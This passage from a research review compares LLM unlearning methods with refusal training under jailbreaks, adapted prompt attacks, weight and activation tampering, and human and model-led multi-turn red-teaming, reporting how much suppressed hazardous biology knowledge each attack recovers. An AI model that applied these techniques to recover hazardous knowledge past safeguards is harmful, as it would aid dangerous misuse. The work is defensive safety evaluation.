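Safe Unlearning no longer has a large advantage. Refusal training did slightly better against GCG and AutoDAN, and about equally well on the mixed set. On Llama-2-7B-chat, unlearning did slightly better on the mixed set, with attack success rates of 15.2% for refusal training, 13.5% for Safe Unlearning and 11.2% for circuit breakers. These differences are small compared with the gap between 54.3% and 0.8% in the study without jailbreaks. Refusal training also reduced general ability more, lowering Llama-3-8B's score on the ten-point MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.51, compared with 7.82 for Safe Unlearning.

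Every method also looks worse on the mixed set, where none of the established safeguards lowered Llama-3-8B's ASR by more than about 2 points. The original model was already fairly resistant, which left less room for improvement than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where most attacks succeeded against the undefended model.

To find out why unlearning fails, Wang and colleagues traced which weights mattered most in a model trained with Eraser. In the middle layers, jailbroken requests relied on weights that overlapped little with those for plain harmful requests, which Eraser had targeted. In the later layers, the two kinds of request increasingly relied on the same weights to produce a harmful answer. This agrees with Sasaki and colleagues' maps, which came from a different unlearning method.

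JPU builds on this finding. It keeps a stock of jailbreak prompts, repeatedly selects those that the current model doesn't reliably refuse, and creates variations on them. It then identifies the weights that lead the model to begin complying with these prompts, and trains those weights to produce a refusal. Wang and colleagues call the method unlearning, but its loss has no term that penalizes harmful answers, so it is refusal training by the definitions used here.

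JPU's lead on the mixed set partly reflects its training data. Its stock of training prompts drew on five of the six jailbreak methods in that set and on the same collection of 50 requests, though Wang and colleagues kept the training templates out of the test. JPU also did best against GCG on a larger collection of requests, where this overlap is smaller. A comparison of two versions of JPU on Llama-2-7B-chat also favors the method. The version that kept updating its stock of jailbreaks protected the model better than the one with a fixed stock.

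### Robustness from broken language

An attack also fails when the model can no longer write a coherent answer to anything. In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) show that this can easily be mistaken for successful unlearning. They started with a Llama-2-7B-chat model fine-tuned on the answers to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods and then attacked the models with a well-known hand-written role-play prompt.

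The forget rate below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model withheld the unwanted facts. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of other knowledge the model kept. ReLearn trains a model on made-up replacement facts. Cong and colleagues' method, D2F, uses DPO with a preferred answer that leaves out only the sensitive facts.

| Method | Forget rate, no attack | Forget rate, attack | Fluency, attack | Knowledge kept, attack |
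|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.78 | 2.88 | 0.62 |
| ReLearn | 0.92 | 0.98 | 3.82 | 0.80 |
| D2F | 0.89 | 0.98 | 4.88 | 0.76 |

Gradient ascent and NPO resisted the attack better than DPO when measured by forget rate alone, but both scored close to the minimum for fluency, and gradient ascent left a model that repeated the word "the". Three volunteers also rated the methods on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave gradient ascent the best score of any method for forgetting (2.98) and the worst for fluency (1.06).

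The collapse is partly a result of the setup. Gradient ascent and NPO trained only on the facts to forget, without a retain set, and Łucki and colleagues had already found that plain NPO ruins a model under those conditions. Safe Unlearning avoids this. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4% on MMLU after Safe Unlearning, compared with 67.8% undefended, and its MT-Bench score barely changed, so a general collapse can't explain its low ASR. A narrower collapse, limited to prompts that look dangerous, would not show up on either benchmark. For example, models with circuit breakers often answered harmful requests with nonsense, which an ASR classifier counts as a successful defense.

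The attack in this study was also a mild test. ReLearn's and D2F's forget rates rose under the role-play prompt, which was written to stop a model from refusing. Neither method relies mainly on refusals, so there was little refusal behavior for the prompt to remove. Deeb and Roger's doubts about testing unlearning on invented facts also apply here.

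## Attacks adapted to the safeguard

Most of the attacks in these tests were developed to defeat refusals, so they may do little against a method such as RMU, which doesn't rely on refusing. Unlearning could therefore look stronger than refusal training only because the attacks weren't designed to defeat it. To rule this out, testers have to adapt the attacks to each safeguard.

### Why standard GCG fails against RMU

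When Li and colleagues ran GCG against an RMU model for hours, they got only gibberish. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation. GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the compliant opening more likely. Let $J$ be the attacker's loss, which falls as that opening becomes more likely. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for a hazardous prompt $x$ at the layer RMU steers, and let $g$ stand for all the later layers. If RMU has worked as intended, $h(x)$ equals the fixed vector $c\mathbf{u}$ plus a small error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. The gradient for the token at position $i$, which the vector $e_i$ encodes, is then

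$$\nabla_{e_i} J\big(g(h(x))\big) \approx \nabla_{e_i} J\big(g(c\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big) \approx 0.$$

Since $c$ and $\mathbf{u}$ don't depend on the prompt, changing a token barely changes the activations or the loss. The attacker learns almost nothing about which token to try next.

Dang and colleagues count this as robustness, and it does make attacks harder. But the gradient would be just as close to zero if the later layers had kept every fact about virology, so GCG's failure is no evidence that the knowledge is gone. The gradient also describes only small changes to the current text, so it wouldn't show whether quite different text might prevent the disturbance. Dang and colleagues ran no new attack to check this. They cite the two-prompt experiment by Li and colleagues as support.

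Their assumption that RMU steers every token of a hazardous prompt is also too strong. In one question that Łucki and colleagues examined, the first 22 tokens had fairly ordinary activations. The disturbance began at the 23rd, part of a technical term, and affected nearly all later tokens. Standard GCG adds its string at the end of the request, after the disturbance has begun. Optimizing the string to produce a compliant opening doesn't help either, because the RMU model continued with nonsense even when Łucki and colleagues supplied the first part of a correct answer.

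### Three safeguards on one model

Łucki and colleagues redesigned the attack and used it to compare unlearning with refusal training. All three of their protected models started from Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves on the multiple-choice questions made from the hazardous biology papers. The DPO model learned to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct option.

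The redesigned attack searches for text to place before a question, meant to keep the model from recognizing the subject. The search favors text that brings the protected model's activations closer to those of the original Zephyr-7B, so an attacker needs the weights of both models. Łucki and colleagues used only six WMDP questions in the search, then tested the resulting text on the whole biology benchmark. All figures are percentages.

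| Measure | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, adapted attack | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Recovered share | – | 70 | 47 | 58 |
| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

The recovered share for NPO is $(46.0-29.5)/(64.4-29.5)$, or about 47%. For DPO it is $(49.0-27.9)/(64.4-27.9)$, or about 58%. Refusal training (DPO) therefore falls between the two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, so in this comparison the choice of unlearning method mattered more than the choice between unlearning and refusal.

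RMU lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1 point, NPO by 6 and DPO by more than 8. RMU, which did the least damage, was also the easiest to undo. Some of NPO's resistance may come from the damage, because a weakened model might not get back to 64.4% under any attack. Damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because DPO did more of it than NPO, and attacks still recovered more of what DPO had suppressed.

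MMLU also doesn't capture one of RMU's side effects. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, its answer began with sensible advice on washing hands but soon turned into nonsense. Harmless questions can evidently set off the disturbance, and this is RMU's counterpart to over-refusal.

### Attacks that bypass the prompt

Łucki and colleagues also attacked the models directly, using four methods unavailable to ordinary chatbot users. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the biology questions, in percent.

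| Technique | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

With the first three techniques, as with the prompt attack, RMU was the easiest to undo and NPO the hardest. Deleting weights worked with only 0.9% of them removed from the RMU model, 2.0% from the NPO model and 2.4% from the DPO model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples instead of ten fully restored the lost accuracy in all three models.

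Unlearning did better than DPO when the testers tried to read answers from inner layers. They converted the activations after each layer directly into scores for the letters A to D and kept the result from the best layer. In the original model, the correct answer becomes readable at layer 19 of 32. It stayed largely readable after DPO (48.2% accuracy in the paper's table, 56% in its text), but accuracy was close to chance after RMU. The DPO model apparently still computes many of the answers and suppresses them in later layers, while RMU interferes earlier. But this method, like the linear probes Li and colleagues used, can fail just because the activations are scrambled, and removing the disturbance did restore the RMU model's answers.

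### How firm the ranking is

DPO's middle place depends on the setting. Łucki and colleagues repeated the prompt attack on cybersecurity, with models trained for that subject, and also put the questions into the message format that chatbots use. Their accuracies give these recovered shares, in percent:

| Subject and format | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, plain text | 70 | 47 | 58 |
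| Biology, chat format | 62 | 55 | 53 |
| Cybersecurity, plain text | 51 | 43 | 35 |
| Cybersecurity, chat format | 32 | 46 | 29 |

DPO gave up the smallest share in three of the four settings, but this evidence is too weak to rank it first. Its lead over NPO on biology in the chat format is negligible. On cybersecurity, the safeguards had lowered accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, which makes the shares erratic, so Łucki and colleagues relied mainly on the biology results. Still, in each of the four settings, at least one of the two unlearning methods held up no better than refusal training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning is a stronger kind of defense.

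The biology ranking in plain text isn't very secure either. NPO and DPO ended 3 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the limited number of questions alone. Luck in the search for attack text probably matters more. One text that Łucki and colleagues found brought accuracy to 51.4% in the chat format but only 31.2% in plain text. All of these scores are lower limits on what a prompt could recover, since a longer or luckier search might have found better text.

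The attack was also better fitted to RMU than to the others. Łucki and colleagues had studied where RMU's disturbance begins and how it spreads, and they made further changes to the attack specifically for RMU but describe no comparable changes for NPO or DPO. Their better understanding of RMU may be part of the reason it did worst.

The refusal baseline is also a problem because it used DPO, with a $\beta$ of only 0.1 on biology, which pushed down the correct options much as NPO does. Łucki and colleagues probably could not have avoided this while keeping the same measure. A model that had only learned to imitate refusals would probably still rank the correct option first, so its WMDP score would drop little or not at all, leaving little or nothing for an attack to recover. The recovered share can therefore be used to compare unlearning only with refusal training that also suppresses the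 correct answer.

The models also differ in the format of their training data. The NPO and DPO models trained on multiple-choice questions much like those in the test, whereas RMU's designers had trained it on the text of the papers. Part of the drop for NPO and DPO may be a learned reaction to the format. An early DPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained only in the chat format shows how strong such reactions can be. It scored 28.7% on biology in that format and 46.8% in plain text. For the final DPO and NPO models, they put half of the examples in each format.

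### What an attacker would gain

A company that keeps its weights private is safe from a direct search for attack text, but perhaps not from text computed on a similar open model. Łucki and colleagues have some evidence on this from a different attack. They made small changes to the wording of questions at the points where the RMU model's activations showed the disturbance, and on one set of altered questions the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model. Similar changes at regular intervals, which anyone could make without the weights, had no significant effect.

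They then gave the altered questions to the RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model whose weights they had not used to create the attack. Its accuracy improved by up to 29%, so attack text can carry over between models with the same safeguard. The experiment didn't test whether it would carry over to a closed model with an unknown safeguard.

Łucki and colleagues attacked a model trained with RMU by hand, using paraphrases, translations into less common languages and prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. None of these made the model significantly more responsive, so RMU seems to protect against casual attackers.

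Recovered accuracy also overstates what a successful attacker would have, because picking the right multiple-choice answer is easier than explaining it. Łucki and colleagues could fairly easily get the RMU model to write fluently about hazardous biology again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Among the 24 attack texts they compared, those with the highest accuracy did not always produce the most fluent writing, and equally fluent ones differed widely in accuracy. Someone trying to follow a dangerous procedure needs instructions that are both clear and correct.

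### Simple prompts and chat-only searches

Jang and colleagues gave their attacker much less access than Łucki and colleagues did. In their June 2025 study, the attacker sees the model's answers and probabilities and knows which benchmark the developer used, but does not have the weights. They tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, TAR, ELM and circuit breakers, on the WMDP biology questions. The attacks were fixed changes to the question that were not tailored to any particular method, such as rephrasing it, translating it, removing technical terms or adding irrelevant text before it.

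Only ELM was vulnerable. It trains a model to write about the unwanted subject as a novice would, and it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. Adding irrelevant text raised accuracy to 57.3%, recovering about 75% of the loss. With this text added, linear probes could also read correct answers from the model's activations, so ELM had left the knowledge in place and the text interfered with whatever was suppressing it.

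RMU's score hardly changed under any of the prompts, although the adapted attack had raised it to 53.9%. Circuit breakers also resisted the prompts, and both methods kept most of their general ability. TAR and three other methods resisted too, but they had lost general ability. Jang and colleagues suspect that these four resisted partly because their models were weaker.

Jang and colleagues also examined the RMU model's replies. Only about 40% were a valid option letter, and roughly 40% of those were correct. They scored each invalid reply as a guess, at 25%. The overall score should then be about $0.4\times 40 + 0.6\times 25 = 31\%$, which matches the roughly 30% they report. Much of RMU's low score thus came from replies that weren't answers. When the model did answer, it beat guessing by a wide margin, perhaps because those questions were less likely to set off the disturbance.

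None of the eight methods is ordinary refusal training, so this study can't settle whether refusal would have done better or worse.

An attacker without the weights can still adapt by trying a prompt, seeing how the model responds and revising it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, automated this with a method from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a model to write the prompts and shows it the correct answer, which a real attacker would not see. They taught a small Llama model about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tried to make it forget two of them using four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU. On TOFU's main test, several of the resulting models closely resembled one that had never seen those two authors. Under attack, the unlearned models leaked facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of replies, compared with 87.5%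 for the model before unlearning.

These rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if an automatic judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they agreed with the judge on only seven of the ten replies they checked by hand. They had no refusal-trained model for comparison, and facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may behave differently from hazardous knowledge. Even so, the attack needed only text, and it made the unlearned models leak almost as often as the unprotected one.

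### Refusal-style methods under the adapted attack

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper first released in October 2025, directly compares families of methods. It covers twelve methods on Llama-3-8B, with hazardous biology as the forget set, and groups them into relatives of NPO, relatives of RMU (including circuit breakers) and refusal-style methods. The refusal-style methods are DPO, ELM and IDK+AP, which trains the model to say it doesn't know while preserving normal answers elsewhere.

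Fan and colleagues ran the adapted attack of Łucki and colleagues against all twelve methods. The refusal-style methods were at both extremes. ELM had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP kept almost all of its effect. Fan and colleagues show DPO's result in a chart but don't discuss it. Among the other methods, NPO and those related to it generally resisted the attack better than RMU and those related to it, as they had on Zephyr-7B.

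IDK+AP's success seems to favor refusal training, with two caveats. The refusal-style methods had lowered WMDP accuracy less than the others before the attacks, so there was less accuracy to recover. IDK+AP also harmed general ability much more than DPO did, although a few rounds of DPO beforehand reduced the harm.

NPO's resistance also came with a loss of general ability. After unlearning, the NPO model scored 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU, while the RMU model scored 27% and 60%. NPO pushed the scores of all four option letters down to nearly the same value, and when asked to write out an answer, the model repeated a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues suggest that this damage may be why the attack recovered so little. Milder damage may also explain NPO's resistance on Zephyr-7B. DPO, by contrast, left the model's ability to follow instructions and do school mathematics close to the original.

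Whether a method counts as unlearning or refusal training again depends partly on how a study labels it. Jang and colleagues treat ELM as unlearning, while Fan and colleagues group it with methods that train rejections. ELM's failure therefore counts against unlearning in one study and against refusal training in the other. Moving one method between the two families can change their averages enough to make those averages a poor guide.

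*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested several unlearning methods more broadly, using five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, and every method failed against at least one attack. Fine-tuning, a form of tampering, was especially effective, so the result doesn't show that prompts alone would defeat every method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that newer methods related to RMU are also vulnerable to knowledge recovery and may not truly erase the knowledge.

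### Hardened versions of unlearning

Some newer methods are built to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. This was meant to protect the model against further fine-tuning, but it also helped against prompts. Under the adapted attack of Łucki and colleagues, plain NPO lost a significant part of its effect on WMDP, while the hardened version lost none. A second hardened version, using a different smoothing technique, did equally well.

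Fan and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Most of the hardened methods they tested resisted the adapted attack much better than the plain ones, the exception being a version of RMU with adversarial training on its activations. Methods that resisted the prompt attack also tended to resist retraining on the forget set, more than they resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Their explanation is that both the prompt search and the retraining use hazardous material to find the safeguard's weakest point.

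These are the best results so far for unlearning under an optimized attack. But both studies used an attack that Łucki and colleagues had designed around RMU and the plain methods, so it was not adapted to the hardened versions.

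## What human attackers and attacker models recover

An attacker with only a chat window can still read each reply and try a different prompt. The adapted attack on RMU needed the model's weights, and the simple prompts that failed against RMU were fixed in advance. A person or language model that keeps trying new prompts falls between these two cases and is limited mainly by time.

### People against four hardened models

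In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional testers at the data company Scale AI attack protected models by talking to them. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading language models before release. The testers couldn't see the models' internals or probabilities, edit earlier replies or prefill an answer.

The main experiment used HarmBench's 240 standard and contextual test requests. Up to three people worked independently on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. An apparent success counted only if a reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had accepted, so the human success rates are probably a little low.

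All four protected models were versions of Llama-3-8B. Two used circuit breaking, one of them the proprietary model Cygnet. The third had gone through LAT, adversarial training on a model's activations. The fourth had gone through DeRTa, a form of refusal training that also teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer. For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Their "ensemble" counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

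| Safeguard | Best single automated attack | Ensemble of six | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa (refusal training) | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | – | – | 70.4 |

People beat the ensemble by 19.6 to 65.4 points on the three open models. The Cygnet developers had reported that every comparable automated attack failed completely, though possibly under different settings. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating these results as a direct comparison of people and machines, because the two had different limits on time and computing, and two of the automated attacks used the model's weights. But a success rate below 10% under automated attack didn't mean that a model was safe from a patient person.

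The table also allows an indirect comparison of refusal training with unlearning under human attack, because it includes circuit breakers, the defense in it most closely related to unlearning. People succeeded on 211 of 240 requests against DeRTa, which is refusal-trained, and on 124 of 240 against circuit breakers. That is 1.7 times as often, a much smaller gap than under the ensemble of automated attacks, which succeeded about eight times as often against DeRTa. Circuit breaking doesn't guarantee even the lower human success rate, since people succeeded 70.4% of the time against Cygnet, which also uses it. DeRTa is also only one refusal-trained model, so its results may not apply to others.

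The testers' comments suggest one reason for the difference. After DeRTa refused, testers could often talk it back into helping. The circuit-breaker model produced nonsense instead, and doing so once usually ruined the rest of the conversation, so testers had to start again or go back to an earlier point.

### People against an RMU model

Li, Han and colleagues then applied RMU to the same Llama model. They removed the answer options from 43 WMDP biology questions so that the model had to write out its answers. Over 240 hours in total, the testers beat the best single automated attack by 39.6 points and the ensemble by 25.6.

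People evidently recovered about half of the answers. The paper states the gaps in success rate and says the human rate was lower than any on HarmBench. Each question is worth 2.3 points, so people's lead of 25.6 points over the ensemble is 11 questions. The only counts that fit this after rounding are 22 answers for people (51.2%), 11 for the ensemble (25.6%) and 5 for the best single attack (11.6%). These counts are inferred and may be slightly off.

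Li, Han and colleagues say explicitly that this 51% for unlearning should not be compared with the 88% for refusal training, because the data and the evaluation differed. HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful text, and its classifier counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong. The WMDP questions require particular technical facts, and the researchers graded those answers by hand. Testers had 30 minutes per attempt on HarmBench but no time limit on WMDP, where they could also choose which questions to attack. They had no technical background in biosecurity, which matters far more for virology questions than for writing a phishing email.

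The experiment still shows that RMU did not put the knowledge out of reach of people who could only type. Since the testers knew little biology, most of the technical content presumably came from the model. The work was also slow. The 240 hours come to about 5.6 hours per question, compared with at most an hour and a half per HarmBench request. A successful attempt took 20.5 minutes on average, so 22 of them would account for only about 7.5 hours. Nearly all the remaining time must have gone into failed attempts. The testers found the model unusually hard to attack, and it was hardly possible to discuss any subject near the forbidden one with it.

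The evidence that the unlearned model was harder to break than the others is weaker than it looks. The attack success rate was only half a percentage point lower than for circuit breakers, and with 43 questions the standard error is more than 7 points. Successful attempts took longer than on HarmBench, where the averages ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, but the HarmBench attempts had a 30-minute limit, which excluded any slower successes.

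The 21 or so questions that no tester got the model to answer also have more than one possible explanation. RMU may have removed the knowledge needed to answer them. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the testers may have lacked the biology knowledge to ask well or to notice when an answer was nearly right. Or the original model may never have been able to answer these questions. The paper doesn't report a human attack on the original Llama model, so we can't tell how many of the 43 questions it could have answered.

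Multiple-choice scores give a rough estimate of how much the model knew before unlearning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the same Llama model originally got 66.9% of WMDP's biology questions right. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly among four options, it knew about 56% of the answers, or 24 out of 43. The testers' 22 would then be nearly everything they could have recovered. The estimate is crude, since writing out an answer is harder than picking one and a long conversation may bring out more than a single question does. Even so, it makes the lower success rate poor evidence that RMU removed anything. Repeating the experiment with biologists, and with the original model as a control, would distinguish between the three explanations.

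### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang tested what ordinary follow-up questions recover without a jailbreak. They unlearned WMDP biology from Llama-3-8B with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, asked each multiple-choice question once, and then followed up. In one setup, they only asked the model to reconsider. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and barred it from repeating that answer. All figures are percentages, and the two middle rows are for models trained with a retain set.

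| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong option barred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 |
| NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 |

The baseline for the last column is 50%, because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right at first and then a third of the rest. RMU is barely above that, while gradient ascent and NPO are far above it. The request to reconsider gives no hint about the answer, so its baseline stays at 25%. With that request, which any user might make, NPO's recovered share is $(52.8-25.4)/(66.9-25.4)$, or about 66%. On Zephyr-7B, the same version of NPO recovered only about 30%, and plain NPO almost nothing.

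Reconsidering may have restored some of the NPO model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and the biology with it. Before any follow-up, the model scored 30% on MMLU, compared with 57% for the original, so it had largely lost that ability on all subjects. RMU left MMLU at 55%, so general damage can't explain its resistance.

RMU has a different weakness in conversation. Pan and Wang had a simulated user ask each model several questions before the final one. When the earlier questions came from WMDP, the Llama RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, which is below guessing. When they were about sociology, the score rose to about 61%. One hazardous topic early in a conversation can disable the model for the rest of it, much as the Scale AI testers found with circuit breakers. An attacker therefore gains less by persisting in the same conversation, but can open a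 new one. The effect could be a serious nuisance for a medical student who asks about something close to a forbidden subject and then changes topic.

The RMU model also revised only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, whereas the NPO model revised nearly all of them. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and don't take it as evidence of deeper forgetting. That seems right, given what adapted attacks and activation edits have recovered from other RMU models.

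### Letting an attacker model lead

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used stronger attacks than ordinary follow-ups, including conversations led by Crescendo's attacker model. They also tried another chat-only attack, a version of the adapted GCG attack, and prompts that put related material before the question. They reported the highest accuracy that any of these jailbreaks reached. To see what else the model had lost, they used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe biology questions close to the hazardous subject. The figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

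| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Strongest attack | Safe questions nearby |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 69.1 | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |

Three of these methods looked similar before the attacks but ended more than 30 points apart. The attacks recovered almost nothing from the RMU model, but it also answered the safe biology questions about as badly as the hazardous ones, and its MMLU score had dropped from 60% to 40%. An attack can't recover much from a model that fails across the whole field. No specialist checked the safe questions, but a few bad ones couldn't explain a drop from 100% to 26%.

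On Zephyr-7B, RMU did less damage and still resisted the attacks, with accuracy rising only from 31.7% to 36.4% under the strongest one. Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% on an RMU version of Zephyr with an attack that Diamant and colleagues also used. The two RMU models may differ, but the gap illustrates that a "worst case" is only the worst result one team found. Diamant and colleagues report the maximum over all the attacks, so their study can't show how much conversation itself contributes. It also includes no model trained only to refuse.

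### An attacker model and two invented authors

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released a study in which an attacker model revises its prompts. In a November 30 post called *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Microsoft Research described the work as addressing the gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

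Gupta and colleagues taught a Llama model with 3 billion weights about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, then compared six ways of making it forget some of them. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. These did badly even on plain questions once the model had more than two authors to forget, so the researchers attacked only the other four: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the model towards plausible false answers. They asked 40 questions about two authors, each in eight styles, which gave 320 replies per method.

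The leak rates mentioned earlier, from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, against 87.5% with no unlearning, are averages over the eight styles. The attacker's ingenuity seems to have mattered little. Direct questions, with no role play or pretended authority, produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The least successful style was multiple choice, at 45% to 70%.

The rates for direct questions may be so high because the models kept nearly everything, even though three of the four had scored above 0.9 out of 1 on TOFU's main test. Or the automatic judge may have been too lenient. It gave 0.739 out of 1, far above the threshold of 0.2, to a reply that named the wrong jobs for an author's parents. A model never trained on the author could produce that kind of reply, and it would also get some questions right by luck, such as whether the author is a man or a woman. Gupta and colleagues don't report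 attacking a model never trained on the two authors, so the rate for such a model is unknown.

They also translated the questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of those replies counted as leaks. That figure may be too low, because the translated test scored replies by their overlap in wording with a reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in another script would have scored close to zero, which could explain why the test found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

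The questions and styles that made one unlearned model leak were mostly different from those that made another leak, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. Unlearning methods may therefore fail on different prompts, so a second safeguard could catch leaks that the first misses. However, noise in the judge would also lower the correlations. All the methods tested were unlearning methods, so the result doesn't show how much their failures would overlap with those of refusal training.

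### The same attacker against both safeguards

In a direct test, the same people or the same attacker model would converse with a refusal-trained version and an unlearned version of one model, adapting to each. No published study seems to have done this for hazardous knowledge. The closest is probably the paper by Rybak and colleagues that introduced REBEL, the attack used in the Microsoft study. REBEL revises single prompts rather than holding a conversation, but it adapts to the model it attacks. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds, keeping the most promising and rewriting them.

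Rybak and colleagues included two models trained to reply "I don't know", one by imitation (SFT) and one by preference (DPO). Under this report's definitions, both methods are refusal training applied to facts. The table gives success rates in percent. A Llama model with 1 billion weights was asked 400 questions about the authors in TOFU, and Llama-3-8B was asked 100 WMDP biology questions. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent with a retain set.

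| Training | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, plain question | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I don't know", SFT | 0.5 | 22.0 | 32 | 93 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.0 | 22.0 | 28 | 69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21 | 31 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 16.5 | – | – |
| NPO | 4.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 60.0 | 22 | 33 |

On the invented authors, refusal training ranked behind gradient difference and RMU but well ahead of NPO and SimNPO. On WMDP, it did worse than all three unlearning methods shown. SimNPO was the worst method on the invented authors but nearly the best on WMDP. The choice of method and subject again mattered more than the choice between refusal and unlearning.

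The WMDP column may be unreliable because REBEL stops when a prompt gets the model to favor the correct letter. With four options and thousands of prompts, a model that knew nothing could appear to leak most of the answers if its guesses shifted with the wording, while a model that always favored the same letter would look robust. The attacker also sees the correct answer and could slip hints into the prompt. Diamant and colleagues dropped PAIR from their tests because its prompts often gave away clues or parts of the answers. Feng and colleagues had raised a similar objection to tests that teach a model new information while trying to recover the old. A model that had never learned the material would again have been the right control.

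The 93% is also hard to reconcile with other results. Rybak and colleagues' table labels the model IDKNLL, their name for the version trained by imitation, but their text appears to call it IDK+AP. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, IDK+AP kept almost all of its effect under the adapted attack. If the model is IDK+AP, the same method was among the most resistant to Fan and colleagues' prompt search but the least resistant to Rybak and colleagues' search.

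REBEL's leak rates on TOFU are much lower than the Microsoft study's, and RMU, one of the safest methods in the Microsoft study, is the leakiest in REBEL. REBEL used a stricter judge that didn't count replies scoring around 0.8 as leaks. It also used a smaller model and made it forget 20 authors instead of two, so the stricter judge probably doesn't explain all of the differences.

One experiment in their paper tested persistence separately from skill by sending the same prompt up to 1,000 times and counting a success if any reply leaked. On TOFU, the success rate rose from 2.0% to 45.3% against SimNPO and from 4.8% to 18.8% against NPO. It stayed below 5% against both "I don't know" models and reached only 1.8% against RMU. An attacker can therefore succeed against some unlearned models just by repeating a prompt, if the system allows enough retries.

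The available comparisons on real conversations use fixed transcripts. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, adding NPO to refusal training made little difference. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) used the same approach with Crescendo, on both harmful requests and WMDP biology. GPT-4o-mini wrote the user's side over as many as ten turns, and the base model supplied the replies. Testing every method on the same conversations keeps the attack equal, but it removes the attacker's main advantage, the chance to react to the protected model's behavior.

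*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested unlearned and refusal-trained models in separate experiments, and used Cascade, a strong proprietary multi-turn attacker, only on the nine refusal-trained models. Among those nine, the models that were easier to break by tampering with activations or weights also tended to be easier for Cascade to break. If the same held for unlearned models, RMU's weakness to such tampering would suggest that it is also weak against a skilled conversational attacker.

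## Choosing between removal and refusal

No safeguard did best in every test, but a developer only needs one that suits a particular release. The choice depends mainly on what an attacker can do with the model, which differs between a chat window, a fine-tuning service and published weights.

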